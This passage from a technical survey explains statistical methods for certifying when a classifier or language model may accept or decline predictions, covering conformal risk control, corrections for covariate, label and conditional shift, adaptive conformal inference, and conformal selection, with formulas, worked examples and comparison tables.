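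The method splits the calibration set in two. The first part is used to find combinations of settings that no other combination beats on every measure, such as accuracy and running cost, and to rank them by how likely they are to pass. The second part is used to test them in that order with a fixed-sequence test. To control several error rates together, the method uses the largest p-value for each combination, so a combination passes only if it meets every limit. The drawback is that the labels used to choose the order cannot also count as evidence in the test.

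### Covering the whole search at once

*Neyman-Pearson Classification with Indecisions* (Rava and Gang, 2026) presents a method that needs neither a fixed order nor a correction for the number of thresholds. It considers systems with two possible answers, such as "will default" and "will repay". The system gives one answer for low scores, the other for high scores, and no answer for scores in between, so the operator must choose two thresholds.

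Rava and Gang limit the error rate separately for people who will in fact default and people who will repay, counting only those who receive an answer. The overall selective error rate is a weighted average of these two rates, so keeping both at or below 5% also keeps the overall rate at or below 5%. This is stricter than limiting only the overall rate, which a system could do while getting most of a rare class wrong.

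For a class with e errors and k correct decisions, the test statistic is the average, over all error rates r between 0 and alpha, of

(r/alpha)^e × ((1 − r)/(1 − alpha))^k

Each term compares how likely the counts are under error rates r and alpha. It also equals the money a gambler would have after betting, with a fixed stake, that the error rate is below alpha, as in the betting intervals of Waudby-Smith and Ramdas. Averaging the terms corresponds to splitting the gambler's starting money among many stakes.

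Rava and Gang compare every unsafe pair of thresholds with one imaginary gambler, who bets on a sequence of decisions that are each wrong with probability exactly alpha. They prove that the statistic for any pair whose true error rate is above alpha is no higher than the gambler's money after the same number of decisions. If the money never exceeds a critical value, no unsafe pair can pass. Ville's result would give a valid critical value, but Rava and Gang calculate the exact probability that the money ever exceeds a given value, which gives a lower critical value and lets more pairs pass.

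They compared the method with two versions of *Learn then Test*, one using fixed-sequence testing and the other using Holm's method. They ran 5,000 simulated repetitions of each setting, with both targets at 10% and delta at 5%. In one setting, each class followed a normal distribution and there were 1,000 calibration cases. When the classes overlapped moderately, the new method declined 42.2% of cases, compared with 42.6% for fixed-sequence testing and 69.2% for Holm's method. A rule based on the true distributions would have declined 19.4%.

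The new method's advantage was much larger when the classes formed overlapping rings and there were only 200 calibration cases. At one level of overlap, it declined 20.1% of cases, while fixed-sequence testing declined 77.6% and Holm's method 99.9%. The score was harder to learn from so few cases, which often made the order learned from the training data poor, and fixed-sequence testing stopped before it reached good pairs. The new method was still more cautious than required, breaking either limit in at most 0.54% of repetitions when delta allowed 5%.

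### Conformal risk control and why it does not apply directly

Anastasios Angelopoulos and four co-authors released conformal risk control in 2022. It gives a weaker guarantee than the methods above, because it limits the expected loss averaged over calibration sets and has no delta. It extends split conformal prediction from simple misses to any loss between 0 and 1 that cannot increase as the prediction sets grow. With n calibration cases, the operator chooses the smallest sets for which

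total calibration loss + 1 ≤ alpha × (n + 1)

With 1,000 cases and a target of 5%, the total calibration loss can be up to 49.05.

The added 1 stands for the new case, whose loss is unknown but is at most 1. If the operator knew that loss, they could choose the smallest sets with an average loss of at most alpha over all n + 1 cases. Because the cases are exchangeable, the expected loss on the new case would then be at most alpha. Counting the unknown loss as 1 gives sets at least as large, and larger sets cannot have a higher loss.

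An operator could apply this to an acceptance rule by giving a loss of 1 to every case that is accepted and wrong, and 0 to all others. A stricter rule never increases this loss, so the method works, but it limits accepted errors as a share of all cases. As with single-answer prediction sets, selective error can then be as high as alpha divided by the acceptance rate.

Averaging over only the accepted cases doesn't solve the problem, because that average can rise when the rule becomes stricter. The operator also sets the threshold using the calibration cases but not the new case, so an accepted new case is no longer exchangeable with the accepted calibration cases.

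### Selective forms of conformal risk control

*Selective Conformal Risk Control* (Xu, Guo and Wei, 2025) uses two thresholds. The first determines which cases to accept and guarantees a minimum acceptance rate. The second sets the size of the prediction sets for the accepted cases and limits their expected loss. The paper presents two versions of the method, which handle exchangeability differently.

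In the first version, the operator includes the new case's score when setting the acceptance threshold. This keeps the accepted cases exchangeable, as in the method of Bao and colleagues, but the operator must recompute the threshold for every new case.

The second version sets the acceptance threshold once, from the calibration cases alone. It then limits accepted losses as a share of all cases, with the target lowered to alpha times a lower bound on the acceptance rate. This bound comes from the Dvoretzky-Kiefer-Wolfowitz inequality. If the rule accepts 700 of 1,000 calibration cases, with an alpha of 10% and a delta of 5%, the lower bound is 65.7%. The accepted cases may then contain at most 64 misses, rather than the 70 that would be exactly 10% of them.

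The delta in this version covers only the estimate of the acceptance rate. The loss is still averaged over calibration sets, so the operator does not get a certificate. The paper's formulas also wrongly round the permitted loss up instead of down. With 100 accepted calibration cases and a 5% target, rounding up permits five misses instead of four, which raises the expected miss rate to 5.9%. The excess shrinks as the calibration set grows.

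On CIFAR-10, with a 10% target and a minimum acceptance rate of 70%, the second version averaged a loss of about 9.6% and about 2.45 labels per prediction set. The method meets its target by adding labels to the sets, so it suits a doctor who can consider two or three diagnoses, but not software that has to act on one answer.

In 2026, other researchers extended conformal risk control to losses that can go up and down. According to *A Joint Finite-Sample Certificate for Adaptive Selective Conformal Risk Control*, these extensions limit the average loss over all cases, not over the accepted ones.

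### A joint bound on error, acceptance and usefulness

A limit on selective error does not guarantee a minimum acceptance rate, so in the same 2026 paper Xiaoli Yu and Jiamiao Liu jointly certify that selective error is at most alpha, the acceptance rate is at least a chosen minimum, and the rule's average usefulness is at least a computed amount. Usefulness is the value gained from accepted cases minus a fixed penalty for each declined one.

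At every candidate setting, Yu and Liu compute empirical Bernstein bounds of Maurer and Pontil's type for selective error and usefulness, and an exact binomial lower limit for the acceptance rate. They keep the settings that meet the requirements on selective error and acceptance rate, then choose the one with the highest guaranteed usefulness. They divide delta among all the bounds and settings, as in the Bonferroni correction, so the operator can choose freely among the settings that pass.

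The method needs a large calibration set. With 15 candidate settings, a delta of 10% and a minimum acceptance rate of 10%, it requires 2,712 cases. For the ImageNet tests, with 35 settings, a delta of 5% and a minimum of 1%, it requires about 32,000.

The new method's advantage on ImageNet depends on what it is compared with. With a 5% target, it certified acceptance rates of up to 27.5%, 80.5% and 82.9% for three networks. A standard method based on Hoeffding's inequality certified nothing, because it divides its margin by the minimum acceptance rate of 1%, which makes the margin 100 times wider. When Yu and Liu divided by a lower limit on the actual acceptance rate instead, the Hoeffding method reached the same three maximum rates. The new method still did better at stricter settings. For the first network, it certified 21 of the 35 settings, while the adjusted Hoeffding method certified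 7.

The new bound has a 22-point advantage over Hoeffding's on COCO because the loss, the share of pixels that the system labels wrongly, varies little from one accepted photograph to the next. At the chosen setting, with about 880 accepted calibration photographs, the formulas give a margin of 3.6 percentage points for the new bound and 5.3 for Hoeffding's. With a 10% target, the Hoeffding method certified nothing.

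The Hoeffding method did better on ADE20K, by 4.3 percentage points with one network and 10.7 with another. The loss there is 1 if the system outlines the objects poorly and 0 otherwise, so it varies much more, and there were only 1,500 calibration photographs. At a setting that accepted 750 of them, the new bound's margin is 7.6 points, compared with 5.8 for Hoeffding's. Most of the difference comes from the new bound's extra term for error in the estimated variance, which is large in small samples. The calibration set was also smaller than the 2,712 cases that the joint guarantee requires, so these runs had no valid certificate.

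For a loss that is always 0 or 1, the exact binomial limit is a better choice than either bound. Bates and colleagues advise using it, but Yu and Liu did not include it for selective error in their comparisons. In the ADE20K example, there were about 72 errors among 750 accepted photographs. With the same correction for 15 settings, the exact limit has a margin of about 3 percentage points, roughly half of Hoeffding's. An operator whose predictions are either right or wrong can therefore use exact p-values with a fixed sequence. If they also need a guaranteed minimum acceptance rate, they can set aside part of delta for a binomial lower limit on that rate.

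## Corrections for distribution shift and the assumptions they need, 2010 to 2026

A certificate limits selective error only for cases sampled in the same way as the calibration set. Researchers have developed corrections for several kinds of distribution shift, but each replaces that sampling assumption with another, and nearly all require more labels or reduce the number of accepted cases.

Covariate shift is a change in the mix of inputs, such as more night photographs, while the answers for each input stay the same. Label shift is a change in the mix of true answers, such as more cats, while photographs of cats look the same as before. Conditional shift is a change in how answers depend on inputs, as when a new disease causes symptoms that used to mean a cold.

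### Where the proofs use the assumption

The exact binomial limit applies to the error rate in the population that the calibration cases came from. It applies to the error rate in use only if the two rates are equal. Hoeffding's inequality, the betting bounds and the p-values in *Learn then Test* rely on the same assumption.

In *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (2019), Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues rearranged the proof for prediction sets so that it uses exchangeability in only one step. Suppose someone knows all n + 1 conformal scores but not which one belongs to the new case. If the cases are exchangeable, each score has probability 1/(n + 1) of being the new one. The rest of the proof only adds up these probabilities, so it still works under shift if the operator can calculate the correct ones.

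El-Yaniv and Wiener's zero-error guarantee does not need the assumption. Their rule for the seals accepts a prediction only when all the remaining hypotheses, including the true one, agree on it, so accepted predictions are correct at any temperature. Shift affects only the acceptance rate. If every new seal is between 71 and 73 degrees, where the hypotheses disagree, the system declines them all.

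### Two worlds that look identical

An operator working in new conditions often has plenty of new inputs but no labels for them, and the inputs alone may not show whether the rule's selective error has changed. Suppose a hospital has labelled scans from last year and unlabelled scans from this year, and the scans look much the same. If nothing has changed, selective error is still 3%, but it could be 30% if a new disease produces scans that look exactly like those of an old one.

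The hospital's data are the same in both worlds, so any procedure will certify the rule equally often in both. A procedure that wrongly certifies the rule at most 5% of the time in the second world will therefore certify it at most 5% of the time in the first, where the rule is safe, even if the hospital collects more unlabelled scans.

Assuming covariate shift rules out this example, because the new disease changes the correct answer for a given scan. But a similar problem remains. Suppose a classifier gets 4% of photographs wrong, with no visible pattern to its mistakes. The new photographs might come from the same population, or from one where the photographs it gets wrong are twice as common, which would make its error rate 8%. Each photograph has the same correct answer in both cases. But if no photograph appears twice, the calibration labels do not show which new photographs the classifier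 gets wrong, so the two cases again look the same.

In 2010, Shai Ben-David and colleagues proved that covariate shift is not a strong enough assumption for learning a classifier that works on a new population, even when the old and new inputs are similar. Some classifier among those the learner considers must also do well on both populations.

In *Certify or Refuse*, Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026) extended the argument to acceptance rules. They consider an operator who wants to certify both a limit on selective error and a minimum acceptance rate, and who knows only how much more common any input could have become. Unlabelled cases are enough to certify the acceptance rate, because the operator can count how many the rule accepts, but the error limit is harder to certify. For any number of labelled and unlabelled cases, there is a population in which some rule meets both requirements by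 a margin, yet any valid procedure refuses to certify a rule at least half the time.

### Weighting cases under covariate shift

If the operator knows how the mix of inputs has changed, the calibration cases can stand in for the new ones. Each gets the weight

w(x) = density of input x among new cases / density of x among calibration cases

Suppose 80% of calibration photographs were taken by day and 20% by night, but the photographs seen in use are split evenly. The weights are 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 for day and 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 for night. Only their ratio matters, so the operator can use 1 and 4. The table applies these weights to a rule that accepted 800 calibration photographs.

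| Accepted photographs | Number | Errors | Weight | Weighted number | Weighted errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 640 | 8 | 1 | 640 | 8 |
| Night | 160 | 16 | 4 | 640 | 64 |
| Total | 800 | 24 | | 1,280 | 72 |

The observed selective error is 24/800, or 3%, but the weighted estimate is 72/1,280, or 5.6%. The rule seemed well within a 5% error target but probably exceeds it in use.

To issue a certificate, the operator also has to allow for sampling error. Liu and colleagues bound the mean of loss minus alpha, counting declined cases as zero. Yu and Liu did the same without shift, but Liu and colleagues also multiply each value by the case's weight. With a 5% target, a night error counts for 3.8 and a day error for 0.95. Larger weights increase the range of the values, which widens the margin needed for sampling error.

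For prediction sets, Tibshirani and colleagues replace the equal probabilities in the proof with

w(x_i) / (sum of the calibration weights + weight of the new case)

The threshold is the smallest calibration score for which the total probability of all scores at or below it is at least 1 − alpha. The method assigns the new case's probability to an infinite score, because the case's true score is unknown.

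Suppose 16 of the 20 calibration photographs in the earlier example were taken by day and 4 by night, and that each day photograph has weight 1 and each night photograph weight 4. Their total weight is 32. A new night photograph raises the total to 36, and 90% of that is 32.4. The calibration photographs' weight falls short of this, so the prediction set contains every label. Without weights, the same 20 photographs gave a finite threshold, but the 16 day photographs provide little information about the night.

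A common rule of thumb measures this loss by the effective sample size:

(sum of weights)² / sum of squared weights

The effective sample size for the 800 accepted photographs is 1,280²/3,200, or 512. If night photographs needed a weight of 20 instead of 4, it would be only 228.

Large weights matter less if they fall on cases the rule declines. In one family of simulations, Liu and colleagues found that the number of labels needed for a certificate had a rank correlation of 0.94 with a measure based on the weights of accepted cases, but only 0.03 with the effective sample size of the whole calibration set.

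Weighting also requires overlap: every kind of input met in use must have had some chance of appearing in the calibration set. If the operator calibrated only on daytime photographs, no weight can make up for the missing night ones. Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis (2026), in *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift*, tested weighting on five engineering datasets, with tasks such as predicting the strength of concrete older than any in the calibration data. The weighted method returned an infinite interval for 98% of the new cases, which they treat as a legitimate way of declining to answer. But when it gave a finite interval for a concrete sample, as it did for a few, the interval contained the true strength only 67% of the time, against a target of 95%.

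Conditional shift is more dangerous because nothing causes the weighted method to abstain. Lawal and colleagues give the example of an engine that has a new fault but produces sensor readings that overlap with those of engines seen before. The weights look normal and the intervals are finite, but reweighting inputs cannot correct for a changed relationship between readings and wear.

The standard method also assumes that the new mix of inputs does not depend on which calibration cases the operator drew. *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution* (2024) contrasts this with feedback covariate shift, in which the new mix does depend on those cases. Such a shift can occur when a laboratory uses a model trained on past experiments to choose the next ones, and correcting for it requires different weights.

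### Estimating the weights

Operators rarely know the two input densities, so they usually train a second classifier to distinguish new inputs from calibration inputs. If the classifier gives an input a probability p of being new, that input's estimated weight is p/(1 − p). This method requires new inputs but not their labels.

Tibshirani and colleagues tested weighted conformal prediction on 1,503 measurements of the noise made by aircraft wing sections. They created a shifted test set by resampling the data with known weights, and ran 5,000 trials with a coverage target of 90%. On the shifted data, ordinary prediction intervals had an average coverage of 82.2%, while weighted intervals averaged 90.8% with the true weights and 91.0% with estimated ones. The coverage of the weighted intervals varied more from trial to trial than that of ordinary intervals without shift, because the effective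 sample size was smaller.

These conditions were favourable because the data had only five input features and one of the two methods for estimating the weights, logistic regression, assumes exactly the form of shift that the experimenters had created. The other method, a random forest, sometimes gave an input a probability of 1 of being new, which implies an infinite weight, so the experimenters had to cap its probabilities at 0.99.

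A certificate has to allow for errors in the estimated weights, and the allowance can be very large. Liu and colleagues assume that the operator can divide inputs into groups in advance, such as day and night, with a constant weight within each group. Their procedure estimates one weight per group and tightens the error test to cover the uncertainty. They ran it in 1,024 simulated settings with delta at 5%. It issued certificates in only 8 settings, compared with 583 for a similar procedure that used the true weights. None of the certificates was wrong.

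In one setting, the procedure with true weights needed 16,384 cases to issue a certificate every time, while the one with estimated weights needed 1,048,576. Other differences between the two procedures account for part of this 64-fold gap. With about a million cases, the procedure issued a certificate every time with 4 groups, 72% of the time with 8, and never with 16.

The procedure also assumes that the weights are constant within each group, which the operator cannot fully check. When Liu and colleagues let the weights vary within a group, so that the more error-prone cases became more common, the procedure issued wrong certificates without warning.

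### Selective error under covariate shift

Liu and colleagues also worked out how many labelled and unlabelled cases are needed. Let the slack be the difference between the highest acceptance rate possible within the error target and the minimum rate, β, that the operator requires. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the smallest slack at which the procedure can issue a certificate is

(1/κ) × √(β/n) + √(β/m) + ρ/κ

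Here n is the number of labelled calibration cases and m the number of unlabelled new ones. κ is how much the error rate of the least trusted cases near the limit exceeds alpha, and ρ is the allowance for errors in the weights. The operator needs labelled cases for the error limit and unlabelled cases for the acceptance rate. Halving the slack requires about four times as many of both.

Liu and colleagues calibrated two language models on SQuAD, a collection of questions about Wikipedia articles, for use on NewsQA, which has questions about news stories. They wanted at most 10% errors and an acceptance rate of at least 60%. The procedure did not issue a certificate in any of the 2,000 runs. Labels they examined afterwards suggested that no threshold would have met both targets. At 10% errors, the weaker model could answer only about 5% of the questions and the stronger one about 21%.

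Bai and Jin (2026), in *Conformal Selective Prediction with General Risk Control*, offer a guarantee that is weaker but easier to obtain. It limits the expected average loss among accepted cases, with no delta. The method gives each new case an e-value E, a non-negative number constructed so that loss × E averages at most 1. The e-value is high when similarly trusted calibration cases have a low weighted loss. For m new cases:

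1. Find the largest k for which at least k of the e-values are m/(alpha × k) or higher, and accept those k cases.
2. For every accepted case, alpha × k × E / m is then at least 1. Multiplying the case's loss by this number cannot make it smaller.
3. The average loss among the k accepted cases is therefore at most alpha/m times the sum of loss × E over all m cases.
4. That sum averages at most m, so the expected loss among accepted cases is at most alpha.

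This guarantee holds for any number of calibration cases when the weights are known, but when they are estimated it holds only in the limit, as the samples grow and the estimates approach the truth. Bai and Jin also describe a version in which the operator adjusts the weights using a model of the expected loss. The limiting guarantee then holds as long as either the weights or that model becomes accurate.

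Liu and colleagues credit a 2025 paper by Almeida and co-authors with a guarantee that uses both alpha and delta to limit selective error under covariate shift. When the weights are estimated, the guarantee assumes they are accurate to a certain level, and it does not ensure a minimum acceptance rate.

### Weighting under label shift

If only the mix of true answers changes, the weights depend on the answer instead of the input:

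w(y) = share of answer y among new cases / share of y among calibration cases

Angelopoulos and colleagues credit Podkopaev and Ramdas with developing this version for prediction sets in 2021. When the software tests a label, it uses that label's weight, just as it would use that label's threshold if each label had its own.

The new class shares are usually unknown too, but they can be estimated from unlabelled cases. Suppose a screening model flags 90% of people who have a disease and 5% of those who do not. In the calibration population, 10% have the disease. The operator accepts every "healthy" prediction and sends flagged patients to a doctor. Out of 1,000 patients, the operator accepts predictions for 865, of whom 10 are ill, so the selective error is 1.2%.

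At a new clinic, the model flags 30.5% of patients. If q is the share who have the disease, then

0.90q + 0.05(1 − q) = 0.305

and q is 30%. Ill patients get a weight of 0.30/0.10 = 3 and healthy ones a weight of 0.70/0.90 = 0.78. The weighted count is 30 errors among 695 accepted patients, so selective error has risen to 4.3%, although the model treats ill and healthy patients exactly as before.

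The estimate of q is reliable only if the model separates the classes well. Here an error of one percentage point in the share of patients flagged changes q by 1.2 points. If the model flagged 55% of ill patients and 45% of healthy ones, the same error would change q by 10 points.

The operator also has to know that this is label shift. If the flag is the only input, the same 30.5% flag rate is equally consistent with covariate shift. The selective error, the chance that an unflagged patient is ill, would be 4.3% under label shift but would stay at 1.2% under covariate shift. The operator cannot tell which applies from unlabelled data, however much there is. Medical knowledge may support assuming label shift, since diseases cause symptoms. Otherwise, the operator needs new labels.

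### Allowing for any shift up to a stated size

An operator who does not know what kind of shift to expect may still be willing to assume a limit on its size. One measure of size is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. If this distance is at most ε, no event's probability changes by more than ε, so prediction sets with 95% coverage before the shift have coverage of at least 95% − ε afterwards.

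Selective error is more sensitive. If it was r before the shift and the rule accepted a share a of all cases, then

selective error after the shift ≤ r + ε/a

The worst case is a shift that turns correct accepted predictions into wrong ones. If the rule accepted half the cases and 3% of those were wrong, a shift of 1% could raise the error rate among accepted cases to 5%, and a shift of 5% could raise it to 13%. To keep a 5% target under a shift of up to 1%, the operator would have to certify a limit of 3%.

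Maxime Cauchois and colleagues developed prediction sets of this kind in 2020, using a broader family of distances called f-divergences. These sets also protect against conditional shift, because the distance applies to inputs and answers together. For the same reason, the operator cannot use unlabelled cases to check that the distance is small, and has to assume a value for ε. Guarding against the worst possible shift can also leave no predictions to accept. In the simulations by Liu and colleagues, a method built to withstand every shift within a stated bound issued no certificates in any of the 1,024 settings.

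### How much coverage an unknown drift can cost

Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, calculated how much coverage prediction sets can lose without assuming anything about the shift. The operator gives each calibration case a fixed weight between 0 and 1, chosen without looking at the data, and computes a weighted threshold in which the new case has weight 1. Then

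coverage ≥ 1 − alpha − (sum of w_i × d_i) / (1 + sum of w_i)

d_i is the total variation distance between the distribution of all the scores as collected and their distribution after calibration case i and the new case swap places. If the cases are exchangeable, swapping doesn't change the distribution, so every d_i is zero and no coverage is lost, whatever weights the operator chose. If the cases are independent, d_i is at most twice the total variation distance between the distributions of case i and the new case.

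Suppose 1,000 independent calibration cases arrived one after another while the distribution drifted slowly, so that the distribution of a case j places back is at a distance of 0.0001 × j from that of the new case. With equal weights, coverage falls by at most about 10 percentage points, so sets with a 90% target are guaranteed only about 80% coverage. Weighting a case j places back by 0.99^j reduces the maximum loss to about 2 points, but the 1,000 cases then have an effective sample size of only about 200. Setting all the weights to zero prevents any loss of coverage, but every set then contains every possible answer.

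The distances concern only the scores, so a change in features that the model ignores, such as the resolution of a photograph, may not affect them. But the operator does not know the distances, so the formula cannot give a guaranteed number in practice. Barber and colleagues recommend using it where there is some prior reason to expect small or gradual changes, and then giving recent cases more weight. They add that the data alone cannot show in advance whether coverage will be too low or too high.

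The loss of coverage also raises the upper limit on the error rate among cases accepted because their prediction sets contain a single answer. With a target miscoverage rate of 10%, a 2-point loss of coverage and half the cases accepted, the limit rises from 20% to 24%.

### Adjusting after every answer

Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès took a different approach in 2021 for systems that learn the true answer soon after each prediction. Their method, adaptive conformal inference, starts with a working level a equal to alpha and updates it after each case:

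new a = a + γ × (alpha − miss)

Here miss is 1 if the set left out the true answer and 0 otherwise, and γ is a small step size. With alpha at 10% and γ at 0.01, each miss lowers a by 0.009, which makes later sets larger, and each success raises a by 0.001, which makes them smaller. These changes cancel out when one set in ten misses.

The guarantee follows from adding up the updates:

1. If a falls below 0, the set contains every answer and cannot miss, so a rises again. If a exceeds 1, the set is empty and must miss, so a falls again. It therefore always stays between −γ and 1 + γ.
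2. After T cases, the total change in a equals γ × (alpha × T − number of misses).
3. Since a can change only by a limited amount, the number of misses must stay close to alpha × T.

With these settings, the share of misses over 10,000 cases is between 9.09% and 10.91%. This holds for every sequence of cases, even one that an adversary chooses, because the proof does not rely on probability.

The guarantee holds only on average over the long run. Starting from a level of 10%, the method could miss 12 cases in a row before its sets contained every possible answer. With γ at 0.001, it could miss 112. These misses may come during an emergency, when good predictions matter most, and the method can make up for them later with sets too large to be useful.

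Bao and colleagues combined this update with their method for selected cases, changing the level only when the system selects a case. With suitable settings, the combined method limits the long-run share of misses among selected cases under any shift. It still needs the true answers for those cases, which an operator who accepts predictions without checking them may never get.

An operator who can buy labels can instead label a sample of the new cases. *Drift-to-Action Controllers* (2026) divides incoming cases into windows and labels a random sample from the current one. It then computes an upper limit on the selective error in that window, which stays valid however often the operator checks it as labels arrive. Because the sample comes from the current window, the operator need not assume anything about how its cases differ from earlier ones. Each window needs new labels (at least 59 accepted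 cases for a 5% target at 95% confidence), and the limit does not apply to the next window.

### Declining where the new inputs leave room for doubt

Shafi Goldwasser, Adam Kalai and co-authors showed in 2020 that abstention can protect against any covariate shift, even if an adversary chooses the new inputs. Their method needs the new inputs in advance, but not their answers. It also makes the same strong assumption as El-Yaniv and Wiener, that the answers are noise-free and come from a rule in a known class of hypotheses.

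El-Yaniv and Wiener's rule already makes no errors under these conditions, but for classes such as linear classifiers it may decline everything. Goldwasser and colleagues allow a few errors and use the new inputs to find the disagreements that matter:

1. Choose a hypothesis that fits all the labelled cases.
2. Look for another hypothesis that agrees with it on every labelled case but disagrees on a sizeable share of the new cases not yet declined.
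3. If there is one, decline the new cases on which the two disagree, and repeat step 2.
4. When there is none left, accept the remaining predictions.

In effect, the method declines to predict on cases where rules that fit the labelled data would give different answers. The true rule agrees with the chosen hypothesis on every labelled case, so once the search ends, the two cannot disagree on many of the accepted cases. Few of the accepted predictions are therefore wrong.

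It also declines few cases from the original distribution. Every hypothesis found in step 2 agrees with the chosen one on all the labelled cases, so with enough labelled cases, the two hypotheses rarely disagree on further cases from that distribution. The search takes few rounds because each round declines a sizeable share of the new cases. Ignoring logarithmic factors, both the error rate and the share of cases declined from the original distribution shrink in proportion to √(d/n), where n is the number of labelled cases and d is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension of the class.

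The error rate here counts errors on accepted cases as a share of all new cases. Selective error, the error rate among accepted cases alone, can be much higher if the method accepts few cases, and it isn't guaranteed to accept many. The assumption about the hypothesis class is also hard to satisfy. If the class is too small to contain the true rule, the argument fails. If it is as flexible as a large neural network, some hypothesis will fit the labelled cases and disagree with the prediction almost anywhere else, so the method may decline nearly everything unfamiliar.

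The table lists what each correction requires and what the operator gets in return.

| Type of shift | What must be known | What is guaranteed |
|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift, known weights | Ratio of new to old input density, with overlap | Average coverage, or a limit on expected loss among accepted cases; with alpha and delta, a limit on selective error |
| Covariate shift, estimated weights | Unlabelled new inputs, and groups within which the weight is constant | Selective error and a minimum acceptance rate, with failure probability delta; without the groups, only limiting guarantees |
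| Label shift | New shares of each answer | Average coverage; approximate if the shares are estimated |
| Any shift up to a stated size | An upper limit on the distance between old and new distributions | Coverage or selective error under the worst such shift |
| Unknown drift | Distances between past and new cases, to put a number on the loss | Average coverage, less a weighted average of the distances |
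| Any shift, with an answer after each case | The true answers, soon after prediction | Long-run average coverage, with no promise for any one period |
| Any shift, with fresh random labels | Labels for a random sample of the current window | Selective error in that window, with a stated failure probability |
| Any covariate shift, with noise-free answers | Unlabelled new inputs, and a hypothesis class containing the true rule | Few accepted errors as a share of all new cases, and few old-style cases declined |
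| Conditional shift of unknown size, with no new labels | Nothing beyond the old labels and new inputs | No useful guarantee |

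## Accepting language model outputs, 2022 to 2026

A language model can word a correct answer in many ways, so a person or a program has to grade each output. Once every calibration output is graded right or wrong, an operator can use the exact binomial limit to search for a threshold, just as with photographs. Newer methods pick trustworthy outputs from a batch, delete doubtful claims or pass hard cases to another model, but they all assume the grades are correct.

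### Grading and scoring text

Reading thousands of answers takes a lot of work, so researchers mostly use software to compare each one with a reference answer. *Conformal Alignment* (Gui, Jin and Ren, 2024) counts a trivia answer as correct if it scores at least 0.3 on ROUGE-L, which measures how many words two texts share in the same order. *COIN* (Wang, Duan and colleagues, 2025) uses a model that compares the meaning of sentences, and requires a similarity of at least 0.7.

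In use there is no reference answer, so the score that ranks the outputs has to come from something else. Common choices are:

- the probability that the model assigned to the words (or parts of words) it wrote;
- agreement between samples, for which the software asks the same question ten times, say, and checks how many of the answers mean the same thing;
- a probe, which is a small classifier that predicts correctness from the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while writing;
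- a verdict from the same model or another one on whether the answer is true.

All of these confidence measures can mislead. A model that gives the same false answer ten times has perfect agreement. Gui and colleagues asked two language models how likely their own answers were to be true. They accepted an answer if the stated probability was at least one minus the target error rate, such as 95% for a 5% target. The error rate among the accepted answers was well above the target.

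The choice of score also affects how many outputs an operator can accept. Balaji (2026), in *Certified by Abstention*, tested seven small open models on school maths problems, with each model's overall error rate as the target. Scoring solutions with a probe let the operator accept about 1.8 times as many as scoring them with token probabilities.

### Conformal selection

When an operator has many outputs waiting at once, such as a day's radiology reports, conformal selection can choose which to accept. Jin and Candès (2022), in *Selection by Prediction with Conformal p-values*, developed it for tasks such as shortlisting drug candidates, where accepting every case with a single-answer prediction set works badly. In one of their datasets, only 3% of the molecules were active against HIV. When they picked the molecules whose prediction set contained only "active", about 80% of the picks were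 inactive with 90% sets, and more than 35% with 99% sets.

For language model outputs, the method has four steps:

1. Grade and score n calibration outputs.
2. For each new output, count the wrong calibration outputs that score at least as high. Its p-value is (1 + this count) / (n + 1).
3. Sort the m new outputs by p-value, smallest first. The cutoff for the k-th is alpha × k/m.
4. Find the largest k for which the k-th p-value is at or below its cutoff, and accept the first k outputs.

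Steps 3 and 4 are a rule that Yoav Benjamini and Yosef Hochberg published in 1995. The table applies it to ten new outputs with a target of 10%, using 99 calibration outputs, of which 20 are wrong.

| New output | Wrong calibration outputs scoring at least as high | p-value | Cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
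| 5 | 3 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 6 | 6 | 0.07 | 0.06 |
| 7 | 6 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| 8 | 9 | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| 9 | 13 | 0.14 | 0.09 |
| 10 | 18 | 0.19 | 0.10 |

The operator accepts the first seven. The sixth misses its own cutoff but still gets in because the seventh meets its cutoff.

A rank argument like the one for prediction sets justifies the p-values. We can rank a new output together with the 99 calibration outputs, with the wrong ones first, from highest score to lowest, and the correct ones after them. If the cases are exchangeable, the new output is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. If it is wrong, its p-value is its rank divided by 100. The chance that it is wrong and has a p-value of 0.07 or less is therefore at most 7%.

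A batch of ten should then contain at most 0.7 such outputs on average. The rule accepts seven outputs, and 0.7/7 is the 10% target. This argument is only a sketch, because the cutoff depends on the batch and all the p-values share one calibration set, but Jin and Candès prove that the guarantee still holds.

Balaji uses a stricter version, which divides by the number of wrong calibration outputs plus one. In the example, the smallest possible p-value would be 1/21, or 0.048, so the operator could not accept any outputs. With this version, the operator needs a minimum number of known errors before accepting anything.

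### An average over batches

Conformal selection limits the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of wrong outputs among those accepted. The expectation averages over calibration sets and batches, and a batch with no accepted outputs counts as zero. An alpha-delta certificate instead limits the selective error of one fixed threshold, with a stated chance that the guarantee fails.

A false discovery rate of 10% could mean that the operator accepts nothing from half the batches and gets 20% errors in the rest. Large and small batches also count equally. Suppose an operator accepts 10 outputs from one batch, all correct, and 90 from the next, 18 of them wrong. The error rates of the two batches, 0% and 20%, average 10%, but 18 of the 100 accepted outputs are wrong. Gui and colleagues point out this difference between the false discovery rate and selective error. They add that Benjamini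 and Hochberg preferred the false discovery rate because no procedure can control selective error when every candidate is false. Any rule that accepts anything then has a selective error of 100%, but its false discovery rate stays low if it rarely accepts anything.

Whether the operator accepts an output also depends on the rest of its batch. The seventh output in the table has a p-value of 0.07. If the other nine outputs in its batch all had p-values above 0.5, its cutoff would be 0.01 and the operator would decline it. The operator also has to wait for the whole batch before accepting anything, but could apply a certified threshold to each output as it arrives.

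### Trivia answers and radiology reports

Gui and colleagues apply conformal selection to language models. They train the score by fitting logistic regression, a simple statistical model, on some of the labelled outputs to predict whether an output is correct. In the trivia tests, the regression uses 13 signals, most of which measure agreement among 20 sampled answers. When 2,000 labelled outputs are available, they use 400 to tune the signals, 1,000 to fit the regression and 600 for calibration.

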